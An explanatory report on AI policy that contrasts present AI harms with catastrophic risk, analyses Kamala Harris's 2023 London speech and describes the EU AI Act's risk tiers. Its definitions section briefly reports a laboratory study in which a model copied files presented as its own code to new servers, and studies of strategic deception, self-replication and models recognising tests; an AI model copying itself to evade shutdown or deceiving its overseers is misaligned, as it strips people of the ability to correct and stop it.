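# Why officials have put present AI harms ahead of possible catastrophe

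## What counts as a present AI harm, and what counts as a catastrophe?

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have two main worries about it. AI systems already harm people by turning down job applicants unfairly, producing fake sexual images of real people and helping criminals run scams. Many researchers also think that more capable systems could one day kill enormous numbers of people or escape human control entirely. Since 2023, officials in Washington, London and Brussels have argued about which worry should come first, and many have said that governments should start with the harms that are already happening. Both sides use words like "catastrophe" and "safety" in several senses, so the terms need defining first.

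### The basic terms

A present harm is an injury that AI systems already cause to identifiable people or institutions, such as when a lending program marks down applicants from one ethnic group. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) place such cases at the bottom of a severity scale, along with self-driving car crashes and leaks of personal data. They note that the AI Incident Database, a log of cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm, holds more than 1,000 entries. They estimate the number of people hurt at anywhere from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

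Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or damage on a national or global scale, through misuse or loss of control. In the usual example of misuse, an AI model explains how to grow and release a pathogen well enough that someone without laboratory training could use it as a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help such a person.

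Definitions of catastrophe differ widely in how much harm they require. Grey and Segerie call an event catastrophic only if it affects about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if one of the most capable AI models could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In a 2022 law on global catastrophic risk, the US Congress gave no number and referred instead to events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). Whether an official is right to call AI catastrophe far-fetched may therefore depend on the definition used.

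Existential risk, the most severe kind of catastrophic risk, is the chance that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses its future. The idea comes from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, point out that the term covers more than extinction. A dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make itself permanently impossible to overthrow would qualify, even if nobody died while it took power. That dictatorship would fall outside the definition in the 2022 law, in which Congress limited "existential risk" to human extinction.

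Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. For example, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) might copy itself to rented servers and keep running after its developer tries to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which researchers presented files to a model as its own code, and the model copied them to new servers when it had the chance. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed could not yet cause loss of control in the real world, but their evidence stops before December 2025 and so excludes all models released in 2026.

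The term "loss of control" describes how things go wrong but not how bad the result is, which causes much confusion. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called it "poorly defined to date". On the loosest reading, it includes a chatbot that gets around one of its own safeguards. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also takes a broad view, in which people can lose some control to AI far below superhuman level. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports a more useful scale from the researcher Charlotte Stix and colleagues. A "deviation" does little damage and is easy to interrupt, "bounded" loss of control is severe but people can end it, and "strict" loss of control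 is severe and very hard to end. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), even a permanent loss of control would not always mean extinction and might leave people alive but marginal.

### Three contrasts that debate runs together

People who contrast "present harm" with "catastrophe" are usually treating three separate questions as one: whether the harm comes now or later, whether the evidence for it is certain or uncertain, and whether it affects individuals or masses of people. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) criticized AI researchers for doing this when they sorted themselves into "near-term" and "long-term" camps. They also distinguished when a technology exists from when its effects occur. For example, today's software that relies on large amounts of data may change people's expectations of privacy for generations.

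Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of what goes wrong when people treat separate questions as one. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on its arriving soon. Etzioni had addressed when superhuman AI would arrive, but Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and how feasible it was to work on the danger already.

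Certainty causes more trouble than timing, because "uncertain" can mean either poorly evidenced or unlikely. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate. Their overall grade was "weakly plausible", which they stress describes the strength of the evidence and not the odds. The grade is low mainly because the experiments used artificial settings and models from mid-2025 or earlier. For the most dangerous abilities, a realistic experiment may be impossible to run responsibly, in which case the evidence will stay thin however great the danger. Reviewers can also read the same field differently. Uuk and colleagues found the evidence tilting slightly against "situational awareness", a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The soundest study pointed against it,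 and the two that pointed the other way could not rule out that models were only repeating memorised text. Bengio and colleagues, however, report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators neither to dismiss loss of control nor to divert resources to it from risks with stronger evidence.

Scale does not consistently match the other two contrasts either. A biased lending program could wrong 100,000 applicants this year without coming close to any definition of a catastrophe, while a single accident that seriously injured 51 people could meet California's definition.

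AI-assisted cyberattacks are hard to classify on all three counts. They are already happening: Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups use general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) in their operations. How much the AI adds is uncertain, because most of the evidence comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely allow confident attribution. The damage might range from one emptied bank account to a crippled national financial system, an example Grey and Segerie class as catastrophic. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, California legislators listed autonomous cyberattacks as catastrophic events, alongside help with biological and nuclear weapons. An official who works on AI hacking can therefore accurately describe that work as addressing either kind of risk.

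Slow damage to institutions is harder still to classify. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed that AI already in use could be an existential "risk factor", Ord's term for something that is not itself an existential catastrophe but makes one more likely or weakens the response to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could push the combatants to build and use worse weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen traced ways in which AI might do something similar without being as intelligent as a person. States that believe they are in an AI race may skimp on safety and stop cooperating, even on dangers that have nothing to do with AI. Surveillance tools also shift power from citizens to governments.

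In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two routes to existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, a very powerful AI causes one abrupt disaster. On the "accumulative" route, smaller harms such as manipulation, data theft and job losses weaken trust, markets and elections. Each failure makes the next more likely, until a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed causes a permanent collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) also describes a slow route and traces the idea to Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 of humanity's potential ending in a drawn-out "whimper". The California definition excludes such a process because it requires the deaths or damage to come from a single incident (California Assembly committee analysis).

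The accumulative argument is a reasonable warning against treating present harms as trivial, but it is not evidence that they will add up to a collapse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their account as a hypothesis. Kasirzadeh's main illustration is an imagined world of 2040, and Kasirzadeh also grants that some social harms have no existential implications. There is solid evidence that deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people) are a present harm. The claim that they will help to bring down civilisation is a claim about existential risk, and the evidence for it is about as thin as for the rest of that subject. Officials sometimes want to present such harms as both well evidenced and a threat to civilisation, which the accumulative argument does not justify.

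### How the dispute reached governments

Researchers argued about this for years before politicians took notice. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite an earlier description of a dispute between "presentists" and "futurists". The presentists complained of a distraction from real problems, and some futurists answered that their own problems were far more important than any others. The tone had not improved by 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. Kasirzadeh recounts that he told CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of bias in AI, were not "existentially serious".

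Two public appeals that spring brought the dispute to governments. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March that has since gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. They treated the two kinds of risk together. One paragraph lists propaganda and lost jobs alongside "loss of control of our civilization", and the notes cite both a paper that Gebru co-wrote on the dangers of large language models and Bostrom's book on superintelligence. The signatories also combined the two in their demands, asking for watermarks on synthetic content and liability for AI-caused harm as well as the tracking of large pools of computing power.

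The second appeal was far narrower. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers deliberately kept it short. They explained in a preamble, reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that they wanted to open up discussion. The statement did not mention the harms that people were already feeling, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address them.

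In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. According to Bengio and colleagues, the summit's declaration singled out risks from "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and also recognised concerns about human rights, fairness and privacy. Ministers could agree to a text that named both without settling which should get the staff, money and legislative time.

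### Four official positions

Some officials consider catastrophe too speculative to be a subject for policy. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took a similar view in 2015, when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Others accept that an AI catastrophe could happen but hold that governments should deal with present harms first. They often add the distraction argument, which is that talk of catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms. Ranking catastrophe lower is a milder view than dismissing it, but the two can lead to the same budget when a ministry has money for only one programme.

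A third group widens the word "safety" to cover every harm from AI, as US vice-president Kamala Harris did in London during the week of the Bletchley summit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make the fullest philosophical case for this in *What Is AI Safety?*. They defend a "Safety Conception", on which AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, against a "Catastrophic Conception", which confines the field to catastrophic harm from future systems. They argue that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on, so it makes little sense to give the two problems to different professions. They also argue that funders will do better if they rank projects purely by how much harm each should prevent than if they rule out present harms in advance. Finally, they warn of "safety-washing", in which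 a company talks earnestly about distant catastrophe while resisting effective regulation.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the objection that catastrophe would then get less attention. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would keep its place if the work deserved it, though they suspect it would not. A government that adopts the wide definition may therefore end up ranking catastrophe lower without ever announcing it. The argument also has a practical weakness, because it depends on funders being able to compare the expected benefit of a bias audit with that of research on deceptive AI, and the evidence for the two is very uneven. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. A safety agency with a duty to show results could come to favour present harms for that reason alone.

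The remaining position is to have separate policies for each risk. The European Union now does this. Its AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk tiers, while a code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control among four "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. Officials still have to divide money and staff between the risks, but each risk has its own rule, and outsiders can see if officials weaken it.

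### A test for displacement

A speech that puts present harms first does not show that anything happened to policy on catastrophe. Displacement means that officials drop, narrow or delay a measure against one kind of risk because they prefer to deal with the other kind. To establish a case of it takes three findings:

1. A measure against one risk was live, for instance as a bill before a legislature, a funded programme or a rule in force.
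2. Officials dropped it, narrowed it or delayed it.
3. The record (drafts, votes, letters, public explanations) shows that preference for the other risk helped to cause this.

The third finding is the hardest to establish, because bills also fail when companies lobby against them or a government changes, and a politician who mentions discrimination while voting down a rule on frontier models may have had other reasons. Preference for the other risk need not be the only cause, but there has to be some sign that it was one. The test applies in both directions, so it would also count if officials moved a bias programme's funds to work on catastrophe. It will miss some real cases, especially those where officials cared so little about a risk that nobody proposed a measure.

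The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, is a borderline example under the test. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but Bengio and colleagues left these out in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. This did narrow ongoing work, although that work was a scientific assessment by independent writers and not a government's policy. The case looks weak on the third finding. Bengio and colleagues argue that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including a United Nations scientific panel that considers the broader concerns. Their reasoning is closer to a division of labour than to a judgement that bias matters less.

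## What did Kamala Harris argue in London in 2023?

On 1 November 2023 Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, gave a speech on AI at the American embassy in London. Some 50 miles away, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was opening the Bletchley summit, which Harris was due to attend the next day. Her audience of around 250 (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*) came from companies, universities, campaign groups and other governments. The passage that people still quote took up perhaps two minutes of the 16-minute speech.

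### From bioweapons to a lost health plan

Harris began with the largest dangers, naming cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed bioweapons "that could endanger the lives of millions", according to the White House transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She said people often call these the "existential threats of AI" because they could endanger humanity's existence. She called them profound and said "they demand global action".

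She then turned to "additional threats that also demand our action", which were already doing harm and which many people felt to be existential too. She gave four examples, each as a question:

- A faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan. Is that not existential for him?
- An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs. Is that not existential for her?
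- Biased facial recognition puts an innocent young father in prison. Is that not existential for his family?
- AI-enabled misinformation leaves people around the world unable to tell fact from fiction. Is that not existential for democracy?

She concluded from these that a definition of AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

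Harris named no real victims, but such cases exist. *Testimony of K.J. Bagchi Before the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights* describes the arrest of Randal Quaran Reid in Georgia in November 2022 after a facial recognition error. Police told Reid that he was wanted for crimes in Louisiana, a state he had never visited, and he spent several days in jail. As for deepfakes, White House officials Prabhakar and Klein (2024) listed depression, post-traumatic stress and a higher risk of suicide among the effects on victims in *A Call to Action to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, so "existential" may be close to literally true for some of them.

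### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger the existence of humanity.
2. That makes them existential threats, and governments must act on existential threats.
3. AI already ruins some people's lives and damages institutions.
4. For those people and institutions, the damage is existential.
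5. Governments must therefore act on this damage as well, and "AI safety" should cover both.

The conclusion follows only if "existential" means the same thing in the second and fourth premises, but it refers to the survival of humanity in the second and the ruin of one person's life in the fourth. A man who loses his health cover may be right that his own life is at stake, but his loss doesn't bring humanity closer to extinction. Harris also went from saying that these harms "feel" existential to asking whether they are.

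The example about democracy uses "existential" in yet another sense, to refer to the survival of a system of government. This is closer to the philosophers' usage, which covers a permanent dictatorship, but a flood of false stories before an election is much less severe than that.

Even the first premise is imprecise, because humanity would survive an attack that killed millions. Both of Harris's examples involve misuse, and she did not mention loss of control.

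Harris was deliberately proposing a new definition of "existential", and the White House knew it. About half an hour before she spoke, her office sent reporters a background note, which Bilbassy-Charters passed on to the rest of the press. In it, an unnamed official wrote that Harris had often asked "existential to whom?" and explained that catastrophic risks are existential to humanity, while harms already under way "can feel existential to individuals". The next day, Harris said that people should define existential threats partly by "who they may harm", according to the White House's *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley* (2023).

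### Equal harms or equal claims?

The argument fails if the four questions mean that a wrongful imprisonment is as bad as an attack on all of humanity. One family's loss is terrible, but the same loss for millions of families is far worse. A house fire or a drunk driver can also be "existential" for the victim in this sense, and if the word applies to anything that wrecks a life, it can't be used to rank dangers.

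The other way to read them is as a claim about what government owes people. The jailed father is as entitled to the state's protection as anyone else, and he doesn't lose that right because something worse might happen to more people later. Governments already work this way in other fields. Police investigate a single murder even though a war would kill far more people, and appeal courts stay open even though a pandemic might be coming. This reading is much easier to defend, and it fits Harris's summary, "We must manage all these dangers".

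If every victim has an equal claim on government, a government should do something about each kind of harm, but a minister cannot decide from that principle alone which to deal with first. The people a bioweapon would kill have the same claim as the jailed father, and there would be a great many of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an attack that kills 10 million people is one in 10,000. The expected toll is then 1,000 lives, which is large compared with most present harms. Harris gave no probabilities and no method for dividing staff or money.

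Harris's use of "existential", the strongest word she could have borrowed from the summit, made her speech more memorable but her argument weaker. She did not need the word to reach her conclusion. She could have said that AI does serious harm now, that governments should prevent serious harm, and that AI policy should therefore cover it. Few people at Bletchley would have objected. The remaining dispute would have been over whether work on present harms and work on possible catastrophe both belong under the heading "AI safety", a question Harding and Kirk-Giannini later took up.

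### More on the agenda, and nothing taken off it

The words "additional" and "also" show that Harris was placing present harms alongside catastrophic risks. Some critics of the summit's priorities made a much stronger claim. In an article that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted, the writers listed wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography and wrote that "that, and not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity," was the real threat. Harris never said this. The official who wrote the background note said she was arguing against the belief that governments should have "an overriding focus" on catastrophe, and that she thought they "can and must address both categories of harm".

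Retellings have often left this out. The White House's *ICYMI*, a round-up of that day's coverage, gives the *New York Times* headline as "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris". The Skadden Fellowship Foundation's *Maya Wiley Raises Civil Rights Concerns to Biden-Harris Administration over Harmful A.I* (2023) gives another version of the headline, in which Harris warns that the "existential threats" are "already here". Anyone who read only the headlines could have concluded that Harris had stopped applying the word "existential" to bioweapons and was applying it to biased software instead.

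Chan and Lawless (2023) were more careful in their Associated Press report, *Nations pledge to work together to contain 'catastrophic' risks of artificial intelligence*. They wrote that Harris wanted action on the full spectrum of AI risks, "not just existential threats". They also quoted her on "societal harms that are already happening". That phrase is in the background note but not in the transcript, so the note probably shaped the coverage.

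Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, written in 2024 as Harris was becoming the Democratic candidate for president, errs in the opposite direction. It summarizes her as having acknowledged the existential risks of AI and called for legislation to tackle them. She did call for laws to strengthen "AI safety", but she had just broadened that phrase to cover harms ranging from bioweapons to a faulty insurance algorithm, so she was hardly calling for laws against extinction in particular.

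Harris described an agenda that covered both present harms and possible catastrophe, but she spent most of the speech on present harms. She gave catastrophe a few sentences near the start and one clause in her definition of safety, and she did not mention bioweapons again. When she listed what the administration had been working on, she named deepfakes, privacy violations and algorithmic discrimination. She also asked private donors to protect workers' rights.

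### What the administration announced that day

The announcements tell more about priorities than the rhetoric does. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2023) lists four main initiatives and three smaller ones.

| Measure | What it involved | Risk it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | Tests and guidance on dangerous capabilities, plus guidance on watermarks, discrimination and privacy | Both |
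| Draft rules for federal use of AI | Impact assessments, public consultation and appeals in areas such as health, benefits and policing | Present harms |
| Declaration on military AI | Thirty countries join the US in endorsing legal review, training, safeguards and testing | Some of each |
| Funders' initiative | Ten foundations commit more than $200 million to rights, workers, transparency and similar causes | Mainly present harms |
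| Action on fraudulent calls | A contest to build AI that blocks scam calls with cloned voices | Present harms |
| Standards for authentic content | A call for international standards on labels and digital signatures | Present harms |
| Pledge on government use of AI | Work with a coalition of 38 countries on respect for rights | Present harms |

The AI Safety Institute was the only item aimed directly at catastrophic risk, but its brief was mixed. It would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body for technical standards, and would evaluate models by "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It would also write guidance for regulators on discrimination and on marking AI-generated content. This brief could have satisfied both people who wanted a wide definition of safety and people who wanted a narrow one.

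The draft federal rules were much more specific. An agency that used AI in a way that affected people's rights or safety would have to assess the impact, monitor the risks, train the operators and offer a way to appeal. Three of Harris's four examples involve a person harmed by someone else's use of AI. Rules like these could help such a person directly when a federal agency is using the AI, but they would not apply to a private insurer or an abusive partner.

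The military declaration is hard to classify as addressing either present harms or possible catastrophe. Legal review and proper training make it less likely that a weapon kills the wrong people, which is a harm to individuals. Testing and safeguards might also prevent an accident that sets off a war. Most of the countries that signed were American allies, and neither China nor Russia signed, which limits what the declaration could do about a war between great powers.

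The $200 million, which looks like the clearest sign of a preference for present harms, was private money from bodies such as the Ford and MacArthur foundations. The White House fact sheet included no budget for the institute, so there is no government figure to compare it with. Harris also pointed to President Biden's executive order, issued two days earlier, which would require AI developers to give the government their safety test results.

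Five of the seven items dealt wholly or mainly with present harms. But Harris did not drop, narrow or delay anything related to catastrophe, and she announced a new body to work on it, so the London speech does not meet the test for displacement.

### How people received it

British complaints were mostly about timing. In Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum* (2023), some executives and lawmakers suggested that the US was trying to overshadow Sunak. Harris had also invited research groups to a private event at the embassy, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. Sachin Dev Duggal, the founder of a London AI company, complained that "it undermines the core focus here". Anand Menon, who directs a think tank on British relations with Europe, said in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) that the US had "cut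 across the summit". A British official answered that the US had told Britain about its institute months earlier. Sunak told Harris that the speech was "incredibly significant", according to the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023), but he was greeting her as host in front of cameras and was unlikely to criticize it.

Politico's reporters, in an article reprinted in the Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024), saw a substantive disagreement. They called the "full spectrum" passage "a gentle rebuke" to a summit preoccupied with existential risk, and White House officials told them that Harris had included it on purpose. Matt Clifford, who was running the summit for Sunak, called the distinction between short-term and long-term risks "overblown", because companies were already training far more powerful models. That is a fair reply to anyone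 who treats catastrophe as a distant risk, but it does not quite address Harris's point that some people had already been hurt.

Civil rights advocates and their allies in Congress gave the speech its warmest praise. Representative Sara Jacobs and Senator Edward Markey had written to Harris the day before the speech to urge attention to civil rights. They welcomed her "inclusive definition of AI safety" in *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2023). Maya Wiley, who led a large coalition of civil rights groups, called the speech a "counterweight" to the interests of big technology companies.

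The most hostile review was The Spectator Australia's *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023). Its writer observed that people cancel the wrong health plans, spread lies and jail the innocent without AI, and that AI is supposed to make up for human error. This objection has some force, because Harris did not say whether algorithms make such mistakes more often than clerks and police officers do, and without that comparison it is hard to know how much harm AI adds. But a man wrongly jailed because of an AI error needs a remedy however often human detectives make mistakes. The writer also complained that "not everything is about civil rights", since badly programmed technology might kill everyone. Harris had said near the start that AI could endanger humanity's existence, so this complaint was really about how quickly she moved on.

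### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Harris's emphasis was older than the summit. In the speech she traced the administration's work back to its "AI Bill of Rights", by which she meant the White House OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The OSTP is the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. It published the Blueprint in October 2022, after a year of public consultation and about eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Blueprint was guidance and created no new legal rights. It sets out five protections:

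- Automated systems should be safe and should work.
- Algorithms should not discriminate.
- People should have control over their data.
- People should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached its result.
- People should be able to reach a human being who can put mistakes right.

Two of Harris's four London examples had already appeared in 2022. In the post that launched the Blueprint, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) dedicated it to, among others, older Americans who had lost health benefits after "an algorithm change" and fathers whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Their list did not include Harris's other two examples, the deepfake photographs and the flood of disinformation.

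Harris had her own reasons to favour this approach. After meeting the heads of AI companies in May 2023, she recalled in the White House's *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (2023) that she had protected elderly people from online scammers as attorney general of California. That July she met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders to discuss AI, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023). At Bletchley she attributed her worry about disinformation to her time on the Senate committee that investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. In London she called present harms "additional" because the summit had started with catastrophic risks, while her own administration had started with civil rights.

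None of the Blueprint's five protections mentions extinction, bioweapons or loss of control. The first does say that systems should not endanger "your safety or the safety of your community", which could be stretched to cover a pandemic, but the Blueprint's scope shows that it was written with other harms in mind. It applies to any automated system that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services, however simple or advanced the technology. White House OSTP staff remarked that fairly unsophisticated tools can do the same damage as advanced ones. The Blueprint therefore covers a crude scoring program that helps a landlord choose tenants, but it might not cover a far more powerful model that nobody uses to make decisions about people.

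## Why did the EU sort AI by how it is used?

The Blueprint was only guidance, but the European Union (EU) wrote a binding law on a similar principle. Under its AI Act, in force since August 2024, the strictness of most rules depends much more on what people use an AI system for than on what the underlying model can do. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, settled on this approach between February 2020 and April 2021, about two years before the public appeals of 2023 brought the argument about extinction to governments.

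### The White Paper of February 2020

The European Commission first set out the idea in detail in a consultation document, its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The Commission worried about software that discriminates, invades privacy or makes decisions nobody can explain, and about unsafe products such as a self-driving car that misreads an object on the road. It also wanted European companies to use more AI, so it proposed compulsory rules only for "high-risk" applications.

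An application would normally count as high-risk if it belonged to a sector where serious risks are common, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the particular use was also risky. Software that books hospital appointments belongs to a risky sector, but a fault in it would rarely do serious harm, so the rules would not cover it. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification would count as high-risk in every sector. Makers of other applications could apply for a voluntary quality label.

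Facial recognition shows why the EU focused on use. An automatic airport gate checks whether a traveller is the person on the passport, while a police camera might compare every passer-by with a database. The software may be much the same, but only the police camera carries out remote identification. The distinction is harder to make in other cases. Margrethe Vestager, a Commission vice-president, admitted in 2020 that it was "not an easy thing to define", as Janosch Delcker reported for Politico.

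The White Paper did not cover military AI. In a footnote, it also excluded measures against the criminal misuse of AI, although another footnote listed "malicious use" among the safety risks. A terrorist using AI to design a pathogen was therefore outside the paper's scope, regardless of how likely that was.

The European Commission received 1,215 responses to its consultation on AI. Most respondents preferred rules graded by risk over rules for all AI, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which accompanied the draft law of April 2021.

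### The four tiers

The Commission published the draft on 21 April 2021. In its press release, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), it said it wanted to make Europe "the global hub for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence". The drafters had replaced the two-part test with a list of uses. They set out three classes of risk (unacceptable, high, and low or minimal), but they also gave certain systems a duty of openness. Counting that duty separately gives the four levels of the pyramid on the Commission's *AI Act* web page.

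The article numbers below come from the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024).

| Risk tier | Where to find it | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Article 5 | Nobody may sell or use AI for the listed practices |
| High-risk | Article 6 and Annexes I and III (coverage), Articles 8–15 (requirements) | Risk management, suitable data, technical documents, logs, clear instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security, with a formal check before sale |
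| Transparency | Article 50 | People must know when they are dealing with AI or looking at a deepfake |
| Minimal | Article 95 | Voluntary codes of conduct, plus a mild duty on all companies to support their staff's knowledge of AI (Article 4) |

The prohibited tier has grown from four bans in the 2021 draft to nine in the Act now. The original four covered manipulating people through techniques they cannot consciously perceive, exploiting vulnerable groups such as children, social scoring by public authorities, and most police use of real-time facial recognition in public places. The newest ban, which takes effect in December 2026, covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

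The European Commission's *Article 6* web page sets out two routes into the high-risk tier. The first is for AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must check before sale, such as a lift or a medical device. The second is for uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, border control, and the courts and elections.

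The tiers can overlap, even though they are drawn as a pyramid. A chatbot that interviews job applicants has to meet the high-risk requirements and also tell the applicants that it is a machine.

### Where the design came from

The Commission took most of the procedure from product-safety law. Under EU rules for toys, lifts and medical devices, the manufacturer generally decides what the product is for, checks that it meets the legal requirements and keeps documents to prove it. For riskier products, an independent testing body must also confirm this. The manufacturer may sell the product only after these steps, and national inspectors can still order it off the market. The process starts with the product's purpose because the same electric motor needs very different checks in a desk fan and in a lift.

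In the memorandum, the European Commission said it based the high-risk tier on a system's "intended purpose" for consistency with these laws. In *Artificial intelligence* (2023), Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the draft, compared certifying medical AI to approving a car model before it goes on the road.

Fundamental-rights law explains much of the high-risk list. EU law already prohibited discrimination in employment and restricted the use of personal data. The White Paper warned that victims might be unable to enforce these rights against opaque software because they could not find out how it had reached its decision. It added that a bias built into AI could affect far more people than one prejudiced manager could. The requirements for documentation, logs and human oversight are meant to help victims and regulators enforce these rights. Such rights are usually violated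 when somebody makes a decision about a person, so a law protecting them has to cover how people use the software.

The Commission also had to justify acting at EU level. Its main legal basis was Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules where differing national ones would obstruct trade. Malta already had a voluntary certificate for AI, Denmark was trying out a data ethics seal, and a German commission had called for five levels of regulation, from no rules to a complete ban. Article 114 suited a law about things companies sell, but it did not prevent rules for models, which the EU later included in the same Act.

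The drafters also wanted rules that would outlast particular technologies, so they aimed for a definition of AI "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". A rule about hiring software applies whether the software runs on a simple decision tree or a huge neural network, while a rule about one technique may be out of date before it takes effect. The Commission could also add new uses to the high-risk list, though only within areas already on it. Regulating AI by use was a sensible precaution against new ways of building hiring software, but it gave no protection against a product that was not built for a particular use.

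The options that the Commission formally compared suggest that nobody was thinking about such a product. They ranged from a voluntary label to compulsory requirements for every AI system, but none made duties depend on a model's capabilities. The Commission chose compulsory rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest, partly to keep companies' costs down.

### Five systems, one by one

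Article 5 bans social scoring, however accurate the scores are. For example, a city may not rate residents' trustworthiness from their behaviour in many parts of life and then refuse housing to those with low scores. The drafters objected to punishing people in settings unrelated to the original behaviour.

A CV-screening tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk because employment is on the Annex III list. The vendor has to examine the training data for bias (Article 10), make the system keep logs (Article 12) and design it so that a person can oversee it and overrule its results (Article 14). The vendor can carry out the formal check itself. Article 6 exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but never those that profile people. Ranking applicants by their likely performance almost certainly counts as profiling. The EU has postponed the vendor's duties until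 December 2027.

A company with a customer-service chatbot must make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious (Article 50). If an employer later uses the same chatbot to choose between job applicants, the chatbot becomes high-risk even though its code hasn't changed, and the employer may take on the legal duties of a provider.

A spam filter falls into the minimal tier, and its maker may sign a voluntary code. According to *AI Act* (2024), a summary of the law, most AI applications on the EU market were in this tier in 2021, but generative AI was changing this.

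**A general model that could help design a pathogen.** Suppose that a company releases a model that can write, program and answer questions, and that the model also knows enough biology to guide someone through making a dangerous virus. The company has not said what the model is for. Under the 2021 draft, a regulator would have gone through the tiers as follows:

1. The model does not carry out any of the four prohibited practices.
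2. It is not a safety component of a lift, a toy or any other regulated product.
3. None of the eight areas in Annex III includes biological design.
4. If people can chat with the model, the company must tell them that it is a machine.
5. No other compulsory duty applies.

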